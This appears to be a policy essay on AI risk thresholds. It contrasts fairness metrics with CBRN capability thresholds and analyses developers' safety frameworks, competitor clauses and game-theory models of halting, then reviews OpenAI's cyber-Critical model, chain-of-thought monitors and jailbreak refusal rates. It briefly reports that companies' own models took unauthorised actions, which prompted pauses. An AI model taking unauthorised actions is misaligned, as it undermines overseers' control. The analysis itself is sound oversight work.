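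Failing the test does not show that a practice is illegal either. An employer can defend a practice that has a disparate impact by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The person complaining can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally effective alternative without the adverse effect. The ratio therefore works much like a capability threshold that triggers closer scrutiny. It is not a red line, because the law accepts some large differences when the employer has a good enough reason.

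Even this modest use of the number has lost official support. Paretti reported in September 2025 that the EEOC would close almost all pending charges that rested on disparate impact alone. In June 2026, the Justice Department issued an opinion that the guidelines read the statute unconstitutionally insofar as they allow for liability based on unequal effects alone. On October 16, the EEOC sent a final rule for White House review that would withdraw the interpretive parts of its guidelines. According to National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026), these parts will probably include the guidance on identifying adverse impact. Employers would still face lawsuits, because Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute in 1991. The calculation has not changed since 1978, but the government no longer accepts that an unequal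 result is wrong in itself. A threshold for biological weapons is much less vulnerable to this kind of reversal.

### Why one number does not settle fairness

Selection rates are only one possible measure of bias. A tool that predicts which defendants will reoffend, for example, can make two kinds of mistake, and at least three measures describe how often it makes them:

- Precision is the share of the people it flags who would in fact reoffend.
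- The miss rate is the share of future reoffenders whom it fails to flag.
- The false-positive rate is the share of people who would not reoffend whom it flags anyway.

It would seem fair for all three to be the same in every group. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that this is usually impossible. If p is the base rate, meaning the share of a group who would reoffend, then:

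false-positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − miss rate)

Take two groups of 1,000 people with base rates of 50% and 20%, and a tool with a precision of 0.8 and a miss rate of 0.2 in both.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Of these, flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Of these, missed | 100 | 40 |
| Would not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| Of these, flagged wrongly | 100 | 40 |
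| False-positive rate | 20% | 5% |

A flag means the same thing in both groups, since four out of five flagged people would reoffend. Yet someone in group A who would never reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged as a similar person in group B. The company selling the tool could therefore truthfully call it equally accurate for both groups, even though it treats people in group A who would not reoffend worse. This conflict disappears only if the groups reoffend at the same rate or the tool makes no mistakes. In the US court data that Chouldechova examined, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants had reoffended, so some imbalance was unavoidable for any imperfect tool that was equally precise for both groups.

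A regulator could insist on equal false-positive rates and accept inequality elsewhere. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example of two groups with base rates of 50% and 30%. With the same cutoff score for everyone, their false-positive rates are 26.7% and 9.3%. Lowering the cutoff for the second group nearly equalizes the rates by raising that group's to 26.9%. But nobody in the first group is better off, and the tool now wrongly flags almost three times as many people in the second. Chouldechova's formula implies that precision in the second group falls from 68.5% to about 54%.

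The false-positive rate can also fall when nothing has improved, as *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) points out. In group A above, the tool wrongly flags 100 of the 500 people who would not reoffend. Suppose the police arrest, for no good reason, another 500 people who would not reoffend, and the tool correctly clears them all. The rate falls from 20% to 10%, but the same 100 people are still wrongly flagged.

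Better testing won't resolve these conflicts over bias, because someone has to decide whose complaint matters more, and the answer may reasonably differ between bail, hiring and cancer screening. With biological weapons, experts disagree about how likely an attack is and how much AI contributes to it, but they agree that more deaths are worse, so more evidence could in principle settle their disagreement.

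### A general-purpose model has no selection rate

All these measures require a decision about a known group of people. A developer that releases a general-purpose model hasn't made one. An employer that uses the model chooses the instructions, the applicants and the cutoff, which all affect the ratio.

The same model can pass or fail the four-fifths rule depending only on where an employer sets the cutoff. For example, a model might score job applicants from two groups, with the scores in each group following a bell curve of the same width and the second group's average 0.4 standard deviations lower. An employer that wants to remove only the weakest applicants and advances 90% of the first group will advance about 81% of the second. The ratio is 0.9, which passes. An employer that wants only the best and advances 10% of the first group will advance about 5% of the second. The ratio is then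 roughly 0.5, which fails badly. A third company might use the model only to write software and have no selection rate.

Developers can still run tests, such as submitting identical CVs under different names. A large difference in how the model rates them would be a good reason to fix it, but wouldn't show how many people miss out on jobs because of the bias. If thousands of employers use the same biased model, it could shut the same applicants out everywhere, and no employer could see this from its own figures. That is a reason for some scrutiny of the model itself, even if no single ratio can sum up the result.

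In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) propose very different thresholds for weapons and bias. For CBRN weapons, they recommend treating a risk as intolerable if a model raises an attacker's chance of success by at least 25 percentage points at any relevant stage. For discrimination, their threshold is a bias evaluation that exceeds "acceptable industry standards for fairness metrics" and leads to a substantial disparity in outcomes, but they don't say what those standards are. In a footnote, they give a ratio between 0.8 and 1.2 as a typical sign of minimal disparity, but add that it is meaningful only if evaluators also examine people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once. The ratio also measures outcomes, which the model's developer usually can't see.

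### How well do weapons thresholds work?

A precise limit of 25 points can still be a poor measure of danger. If a model raised the chance of success at one very difficult stage from 1% to 2%, it would double the chance of the whole attack succeeding and add 1,000 expected deaths a year in the invented example, yet the rise would be 24 points below the limit. At an easy stage, a rise from 70% to 95% would reach the limit but increase the overall chance by only about a third. Raman and colleagues chose 25 points partly to make the limit comparable with a warning level that Anthropic was already using.

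Developers mostly state their weapons thresholds in words. Anthropic has two. *CB-1* covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to obtain and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. *CB-2* covers models that could help stronger groups, such as moderately resourced teams with expert members, with weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 did. OpenAI's "High" threshold and Google DeepMind's first CBRN level are similar to CB-1, so the three developers at least roughly agree on the lower threshold. Anterola and colleagues caution that they agree only in wording.

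"Significant help" with a weapon is open to interpretation, much as "substantial disparity" is. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.7 (the report released with the model in April 2026), Anthropic wrote that it is hard to be confident about whether a model passes CB-1. It also conceded that, read literally, CB-2 describes significant help that many existing models already give. It didn't consider this reading a good guide to the danger it had in mind and said it would probably revise the text.

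Developers have dealt with this uncertainty by acting before they have proof. In May 2025, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 4 as having crossed CB-1 because it could not rule out that the model had done so. OpenAI applied its High safeguards to GPT-5 despite saying it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold. Using thresholds to trigger precautions is sensible when the burden of extra safeguards is small compared with the harm from a missed danger, but the decision then depends heavily on how much doubt a company will tolerate.

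The doubt is hard to remove because nobody can ethically test whether a model helps people build and release a real weapon. Evaluators test knowledge, planning and individual laboratory skills, which always leaves some step untested. From the same results, a company can conclude that its model has not crossed the threshold if it requires proof of danger, or that it has if it requires proof of safety. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, but still added protections against that level of risk.

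Anterola and colleagues show how much the available measurements differ. On a virology troubleshooting test, the best models score about 52%, while experts average about 22%. Anthropic's trials come closer to measuring help with a whole project. Participants scored 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.97 times as high with Claude Opus 4.5, just below Anthropic's preset warning level of 2. Anthropic then judged Claude Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small and the published figures had no confidence intervals, so both the rise toward 2 and the later dip may be due to chance.

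A randomised laboratory trial offers better evidence, though still not enough. Hong and colleagues (February 2026) studied 153 participants, using AI models from mid-2025. On the trial's main outcome, 5.2% of participants with AI succeeded and 6.6% of those without it did, which was not a significant difference. These rates are consistent with four people out of 77 and five out of 76. With so few successes, the difference wouldn't have been statistically significant even if ten people in the AI group had succeeded, twice as many as in the other group. The result is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers. It can't rule out a doubling of the success rate, which made such a difference in the invented example, and it doesn't cover the models of late 2026.

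Weapons risks suit thresholds better than bias mainly because there is wide agreement about the harm, and because a developer that stops too early usually gives up less than it might lose by stopping too late. They aren't easier to measure, since employers and courts can count the people a hiring tool rejects, while nobody can count biological attacks that haven't happened.

### Which risks the European Union chose

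The EU's AI Act covers both kinds of risk in principle. Its definition of systemic risk includes negative effects on fundamental rights. As Uuk and colleagues note, its recitals (the explanatory text before the legal articles) list harmful bias and discrimination alongside CBRN risks, disruption of critical sectors and harm to democratic processes.

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the EU published in 2025 to help developers comply with the Act, is narrower. It requires developers of the most capable models to always assess four systemic risks: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Discrimination isn't on that list and is covered only by a more general step, in which developers look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. Developers therefore have more discretion over whether to assess it at all.

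The first draft of the Code listed large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk, but a later draft made assessing it optional. Civil-society groups and some members of the European Parliament objected that the drafters were narrowing a law the legislature had already agreed on. Raman and colleagues, by contrast, added discrimination to their recommendations after consulting other experts. Their first version, in November 2024, had defined intolerable risk around malicious uses of a model's capabilities. They argued that a focus on advanced and sometimes futuristic capabilities neglects present harms and lets developers avoid responsibility for them.

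The objection is strongest if the list of specified risks determines which risks companies focus on. A developer with limited staff will probably work on the risks it must assess before optional ones. But adding discrimination to the list wouldn't have established what level was unacceptable or how to calculate it for a model with thousands of uses. The AI Act also regulates particular uses, such as AI in hiring, and prohibits some practices. Those rules suit bias better because they apply where a company makes decisions about people, though they put less pressure on the developer of the underlying model.

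### What might suit bias better

One option is to test each tool where an organisation uses it. An employer knows who applied for which job and whom the tool selected, so it can calculate the ratios that a developer can't. Raman and colleagues recommend regular audits that compare outcomes between groups, and New York City already requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. Developers could help by supplying tests that their customers can adapt.

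Another option is to compare a tool with the available alternatives. The EEOC observed in its guidance on AI that developing one algorithm may produce several others that work about as well. It warned that a company could be liable for failing to adopt a less discriminatory one it had considered. Suppose two hiring tools predict job performance equally well, with selection ratios of 0.82 and 0.95. Both pass the four-fifths rule, but a company that chose the first would have to explain why. This approach needs no universal limit on bias, although somebody still has to decide which measure of fairness to use.

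In the survey by Uuk and colleagues, at least 70% of respondents also agreed that reporting incidents and sharing security information would reduce each of the four risks, including bias. Incident reports could reveal a pattern of bias across many employers that no single employer would notice. They are less useful for a biological attack, because the first serious incident might be the catastrophe that the threshold was meant to prevent.

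None of these methods guarantees that anyone will act on the results. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, point out that bias persists even though people have long discussed, tracked and recorded it. The records are also at risk in the United States. National Law Review reports that the EEOC has a separate, earlier-stage proposal to stop requiring employers to keep the data needed to compare selection by race, sex and ethnicity. Together with another pending proposal, this could remove the main federal mandate to collect such data from job applicants. Without those records, an employer couldn't calculate a selection ratio, and anyone who suspected its hiring tool of discrimination would find it much harder to prove.

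## Why do experts doubt that a developer would halt?

Some respondents to the November 2024 expert survey doubted that a company under competitive pressure would halt. Developers have promised to halt in certain circumstances, but they mostly judge their own safeguards, and OpenAI and Anthropic have made some of their promises depend on what rivals do.

### What developers have promised

The developers that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 agreed not to develop or deploy any model whose risk they could not keep below their thresholds. The commitment is voluntary and each company sets its own thresholds, so how much it constrains a company depends on that company's safety framework. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compares twelve published frameworks, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

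The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) commits the company not to deploy a model that reaches a High capability threshold until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. At the Critical threshold, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. Under this rule, OpenAI would have to stop developing a Critical model if it lacked adequate safeguards, but OpenAI itself decides what counts as adequate, with advice from a group of its own leaders. The rules may also change soon. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds, where the requirement to halt could apply.

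In its *Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)*, Meta wrote that "we will stop development" if a model reached the critical risk threshold and the company could not mitigate the risk. The corresponding sentence in Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* no longer mentions a halt. It commits the company to "implement the measures" in a table, so the strength of the promise depends on what those measures are.

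In its newer framework, Meta also changed the threshold from how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario to how far it would "substantially contribute" to one. A model can contribute substantially to an attack that was already possible by other means, so on a plain reading more models would cross the new threshold.

Google DeepMind has revised its *Frontier Safety Framework* three times since May 2024. Version 3.1, published on April 17, 2026, identifies capability levels that call for additional safeguards, and the company says on its website that it prepares plans for reducing severe risks when a model reaches them. An independent commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the update an improvement but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with limited external accountability. Whether a model has to wait therefore depends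 largely on the company's own opinion of its safeguards.

### Competitor clauses

A *competitor clause* lets a developer relax its requirements if a rival has not met them. Fortune (2025) reported that under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, the company would consider releasing even a model it judged to pose a critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model above "medium" risk.

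There is a reasonable argument for such clauses. In the earlier invented example of biological attacks, a model that doubled every attacker's chance of success added 1,000 expected deaths a year. A second model with the same skill would add far fewer, because attackers could already use the first. Holding back the second model would lose its developer business and protect hardly anyone.

This reasoning works best for misuse, where an attacker needs only one suitable model. It is weaker for accidents and loss of control, because a second poorly controlled system can fail independently of the first. It also assumes that the two models are similar. The second developer has to judge this without inside access to the first model, and has a commercial reason to believe it.

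If several developers have such clauses, the least careful of them can lower the standard for all the others. The standard falls much less if developers must announce when they are relaxing their safeguards and remain more careful than the rival they are responding to than if they may match that rival.

### How Anthropic changed its promise in February 2026

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. The promise was never completely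 firm, because Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones.

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026. Anthropic (2026) said the rewrite would keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor (*Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

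The introduction to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, effective July 8, 2026) describes a collective action problem, in which the overall danger depends on several developers and no single one can control it. If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

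Anthropic now separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. At its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that attackers will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require security close to the fourth level on the research institute RAND's scale. Anthropic itself plans protections at least as strong as those it already uses against simpler weapons, applied to more kinds of use. It says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

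Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations:

- It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to develop one. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument. It will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

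Neither promise applies in a close race against a careless rival, which is the case that worried the survey's respondents, because Anthropic would not be clearly ahead and could not show that all its competitors are safe.

Anthropic's definition of "highly capable" narrows the promises further. A model qualifies only if it crosses the threshold for automated AI research, which requires either that it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. A model that could help design a new biological weapon but could not automate AI research would trigger neither promise. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that steady progress does not cross the threshold, even if it would have been much slower without AI tools.

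Anthropic must meet some procedural requirements if it uses competition to justify proceeding. If it concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and proceeds partly because its contribution to that risk is small, it must publish an analysis of its competitors, the benefits of continuing and its efforts to persuade governments to act. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must both approve the risk report. Outsiders would learn that the company had relied on this argument, but people within its own governance structure would decide whether to allow it.

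Anthropic may still pause whenever it likes, so the title of a February 2026 article in Transformer, a publication on AI policy, goes too far if taken literally: *The end of voluntary pauses*. Anthropic (2026) clarified this in version 3.1 in April, and writes in its current policy that it would "strongly consider" pausing even in cases its promises do not cover. But critics are right that being free to pause is different from promising to. An outsider could have accused Anthropic of breaking the old policy if it continued without adequate safeguards, but under the new one the company can continue in a close race and still comply.

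### Halting as a game between two developers

A simple game shows why two companies might both continue even though both would prefer that both halt. In the game, two developers have new models that have crossed a threshold, and neither has adequate safeguards. If both halt, each gains 4. If both continue, each gains 5. If only one continues, it gains 10 by taking the other's customers and investors, and the one that halted gains 0. Each developer that continues also creates a danger whose expected harm, *h*, is subtracted from both developers' gains. The numbers are invented, and the table gives the result for one developer.

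| | Rival halts | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Halt** | 4 | −h |
| **Continue** | 10 − h | 5 − 2h |

Suppose h is 3. If the rival halts, a developer gets 7 by continuing and 4 by halting. If the rival continues, the developer gets −1 by continuing and −3 by halting. Continuing is better in both cases, so two developers that care only about their own results both continue and get −1 each, although each would have got 4 if both had halted. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise even if neither developer is reckless or mistaken.

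The size of the harm determines what kind of game the developers are playing:

| Harm from each developer that continues | What each developer does | How the result compares with a joint halt |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Continues, whatever the rival does | Better for both |
| Between 0.5 and 5 | Continues, whatever the rival does | Worse for both |
| Between 5 and 6 | Does the opposite of the rival | Slightly better for the one that continues, much worse for the other |
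| Above 6 | Halts, whatever the rival does | The same |

When h is above 6, no law or agreement is needed to make developers halt, because continuing would hurt a developer more than it could gain even by having the market to itself. When h is between 5 and 6, each developer wants to continue while the other halts. At h = 5.5, a developer gets 4.5 if it continues alone, −5.5 if it halts alone, and −6 if both continue. Each therefore has a reason to convince the other that it will never stop.

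A penalty for continuing can change the result. At h = 3, halting is the better choice whatever the rival does if the expected penalty (its size multiplied by the chance of having to pay it) is more than 3. A penalty of 20 with a one-in-five chance of enforcement gives an expected penalty of 4, which is enough. With a one-in-ten chance, the expected penalty is only 2, and a developer that expected its rival to halt would continue. To make halting the better choice, the fines in current laws would have to be large enough and likely enough to be enforced.

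Some rivals, such as companies in other countries, may be beyond the penalty's reach. If only one developer faces an expected penalty of 4, it halts and its rival continues. The developer that halts gets −3, instead of the −1 it would get without the law, and the rival gets 7. This is the usual objection to regulating in one country alone. Yet the harm to each company falls from 6 to 3, because only one developer is still creating the danger.

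The same calculation helps test Anthropic's claim that pausing alone could make the world less safe. In the game, a lone halt always reduces the harm, so the claim would hold only if the rival became much more dangerous once the careful developer stopped. At h = 3, the harm from the rival alone would have to rise from 3 to more than 6. This could happen if the careful developer's research and example had been restraining everyone else, as Anthropic believes its own do. In its policy, the company gives reasons to expect such an effect but does not estimate its size.

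### How well the game describes real developers

Real developers bear only part of the harm they might cause. Suppose that each of two companies, if it continues, causes expected harm of 30 to the world, including 3 to itself and 3 to the other company. Before counting harm, the two earn 10 in total if both continue and 8 if both halt. Continuing therefore earns them 2 more and causes expected harm of 60. Customers may also benefit, but the public could want a halt long before either company did.

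Legal liability moves some of this harm back onto the company responsible, much like the penalty in the game. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that AI companies should be responsible for harms they cause through a lack of reasonable care. Mowshowitz agrees that liability is vital but thinks it isn't enough on its own, because the incentives don't align. One reason is that no company can pay out more than it has. Anthropic was worth around $1.3 trillion soon after its stock market debut in November 2026, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Once the possible damages exceed a company's value, the threat of liability no longer grows with the size of the catastrophe.

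A developer also has to believe that the harm is large enough to justify halting. If one developer thinks that h is 7 and the other thinks it is 3, the first halts and the second continues, so the less worried company takes the lead. Commercial interest also influences these beliefs. Respondents to the 2024 threshold survey strongly agreed that companies may downplay risks to stay below a threshold.

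In November 2026, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he thinks AI can be built safely and that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. Zvi objects that Amodei does not explain why he thinks it can be done safely, or why the company would recognise its mistake in time to stop. How far the promise can be relied on depends on the process that would change Anthropic's mind.

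The game also assumes that the second developer to continue adds as much danger as the first. The argument for competitor clauses is that the second adds less. Suppose the first developer to continue lowers both companies' payoffs by 7, but the second lowers them by only 1 more because attackers already have what they need. A developer then does better by halting if its rival halts (4 versus 3) and by continuing if its rival continues (−3 versus −7). Each is therefore willing to halt, but only if it expects the other to halt too. A promise of the form "we will halt if you do" could solve this version, whereas in the original game at h = 3 each developer would still be tempted to break it.

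Such a promise works only if developers can see what their rivals are doing. Anthropic admits that in many cases it will lack the information to tell whether either of its two situations applies. Releases are public, but a rival may keep its most capable model for internal use. In the study of automated AI research, half of the interviewees who gave a clear view expected this. A developer that can't verify whether its rival has halted has to guess. In this version of the game, a wrong guess lowers its payoff by 4 if it halts while its rival continues (−7 instead of −3), but by only 1 if it continues while its rival halts (3 instead of 4).

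Repetition makes cooperation easier. In the original game at h = 3, suppose that each developer halts as long as the other does, and continues forever once the other has broken the arrangement. Breaking it yields 7 instead of 4 in the first round, and −1 instead of 4 in every later one. If p is the chance that another round follows, keeping to the arrangement pays when:

4/(1 − p) ≥ 7 − p/(1 − p)

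This is true whenever p is at least 3/8, or 37.5%. Companies that expect to release competing models for years could easily meet this condition. They might not meet it if one of them expected automated AI research to produce a permanent lead, because the winner would not have to fear a later round. The incentive to cooperate could therefore disappear near the threshold where Anthropic's remaining promises begin to apply.

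A developer might benefit from halting if doing so earns it a reputation for safety. Amodei calls this mechanism the "Race to the Top". When a candidate accepts a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done so, he writes, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Zvi likes the mechanism but worries that candidates may exaggerate how much they care about a practice in order to fit in.

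The evidence for this comes mainly from a chief executive whose company benefits from the story, though some of it is easy to believe. For example, Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators employee-like access, and OpenAI then did the same. But a developer gives up far less by admitting evaluators than by halting. In the game at h = 3, a good reputation would have to be worth more than 3, the same threshold as for the penalty, to make halting the better choice whatever the rival does. Amodei accepts that competition also drives a race to the bottom. He also accepts that his own strategy contains a tension, because a leading company has more influence on the others but speeds up the whole field by staying ahead.

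### What developers say about slowing down

Some developers now argue publicly that they should slow down together. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed that companies accept embedded evaluators, that democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of AI, and that the United States seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which it could take alone. In an October roadmap, described in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), the company said policies against deploying dangerous models might also need to address the speed of research.

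In his November essay, Amodei called for legislation with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without human involvement. Anthropic also delayed some of its own work, which he described as costly. But he still called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits are great, and that it can be built safely. He also shares some of the experts' doubts about companies. Zvi quotes him as writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

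Zvi wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties. His answer would show which game he thinks developers are playing. If he objects only because authoritarian states would continue, he prefers a joint halt to a joint race, and an enforceable international agreement would meet his objection. If he would reject a pause even with everyone included, he thinks the benefits of continuing outweigh the danger, which corresponds to h below 0.5 in the game, where there is no dilemma.

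ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026) that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and cited Meta's own delay of a model. That delay is some evidence that a company can hold back a release without waiting for its rivals, but it is weaker evidence about a long halt, during which a rival could take the company's customers.

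OpenAI's leaders have moved closer to Amodei's view. In its published principles, OpenAI expects periods when it will have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". In *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30, 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a starting point for shared safety standards. They also defended competition, which they credit with driving progress and helping to prevent a concentration of power.

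OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had made a more specific proposal eight days earlier. According to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), he suggested in an essay that developers agree on a common limit to their models' capability and not exceed it until they can monitor the models' behaviour better. They would have to agree on how to measure capability and what a developer must demonstrate before exceeding the limit. He did not announce any agreement between companies in the essay.

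One of the measures Pachocki proposed is perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting the next piece of text. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's internal code, its logarithm was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Pachocki thinks new capabilities may appear at about 0.68 to 0.70, but he doesn't know what they would be and doesn't propose that range as the limit.

A shared measure would help developers see whether their rivals were keeping an agreement, but perplexity has serious gaps. Each company uses different data, so the values are not directly comparable. Perplexity also measures only the initial training, so a developer can make a model more capable afterward without appearing to approach the limit. Pachocki therefore wants developers to combine several measures and adopt common standards for testing and transparency.

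## What have developers done when a threshold was reached?

Pachocki has proposed that developers stop together at an agreed limit, but so far each company has decided for itself when to stop. Between July and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each suspended the training, testing or release of particular models, for periods of 11 days to at least six weeks. Most of the interruptions to training followed incidents in which a company's own models had taken unauthorised actions. When a model merely crossed a published capability threshold, its developer usually added safeguards and released it.

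### Ratings made as a precaution

In May 2025, Anthropic took the precaution of treating Claude Opus 4 as having crossed CB-1, and released it with the stronger protections that the threshold called for. These included filters against requests for help with weapons and tighter security for the model's weights. Anthropic made the judgement itself, and it did not halt anything because the protections were ready on the day of release.

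OpenAI did much the same in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. The company had no definitive evidence that the product had reached the High level for biology and chemistry, but treated it as High and launched it with the safeguards that rating requires. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had explained in June 2025 how it was strengthening safeguards, expanding testing and adding security controls as its models approached the threshold.

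In February 2026, OpenAI gave its first High rating for cybersecurity to the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex. As before, the rating was a precaution, and OpenAI released the model. Two months earlier, *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk* (Coulton, 2025) had reported that the company was assuming new models could pose a High risk.

In all three cases the developer treated doubt as a reason for caution, which doesn't fit the fear that companies will play down a model's abilities to stay below a threshold. But caution was fairly easy here, because neither company's rules required a halt at these levels if safeguards were in place before release, and both companies had prepared them in advance. A cautious rating would be much harder for a developer to accept if it had no safeguards ready, or if the rating itself required it to stop.

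### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI's framework calls for a halt in development when a model is rated Critical. A model meets the cybersecurity definition of Critical if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also meets the definition if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a protected target from start to finish, given only the goal.

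On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, was Critical. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of tests and expert assessments. It paused internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and better protection for the model's weights. Activities that met the requirements could continue. Automated monitors would read the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works) and trigger a response if they detected a serious risk.

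Many of the paused activities had not restarted by August 18. OpenAI explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that they had to wait until they were moved to more secure systems, and that safety and alignment work would move first. It estimated that its new monitoring needed about 20% as much computing power as the model activity being monitored.

On September 1, OpenAI declared Astra Critical. *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen some answers during training, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, made public only between June and August. Astra did far better on this test than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two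 previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it built an attack that ran commands on a computer as soon as the browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of a well-protected operating system.

In the same post, OpenAI concluded that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. It began releasing Astra on September 3, but initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers and planned to extend access later to people defending computer systems. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might also slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists alignment evaluations by the UK government's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, but OpenAI itself decided that the safeguards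 were good enough.

One published result gives some idea of what "good enough" meant. OpenAI tested Astra with jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden help. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, eight attempts would give slightly better than even odds of at least one success. The real odds should be lower, because OpenAI also uses separate filters and applies stricter limits to suspicious accounts. *Path to Astra* contains no figure for how often attacks get past all these layers together, which would be the most useful one for judging the release.

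### Did OpenAI follow its own framework?

Under its framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It announced the stricter requirements and the partial pause on the same day, but never announced a complete halt to Astra's development.

Whether this met the commitment depends largely on what "specified" means. If the requirements of August 7 count as a Critical standard, OpenAI no longer had to stop all of Astra's development, and pausing the work that didn't meet them was a reasonable way to apply the standard. If they were only a first step towards a standard, all development should have stopped until it was complete. The framework doesn't settle this because it gives no test for when a standard is complete.

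The timing also helped OpenAI. The company formally rated Astra Critical and judged the safeguards adequate in the same post, 25 days after first saying that the model might be Critical. OpenAI therefore never officially had a Critical model without adequate safeguards, although Astra presumably had most of the same abilities on August 7. OpenAI did act on its suspicion before the formal rating, which is what developers are supposed to do under the framework when they forecast that a model will reach Critical.

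In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level, but it did not do so. On August 18 it still described a revision as future work, and two weeks later it rated Astra using the existing definitions. With an earlier update, outsiders could have seen what a Critical standard involved before OpenAI had a model waiting for release.

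On the whole, OpenAI seems to have stayed within the wording of its framework, but mainly because the wording leaves so much to the company's judgement. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI also did not invoke its competitor clause.

### Pauses after incidents

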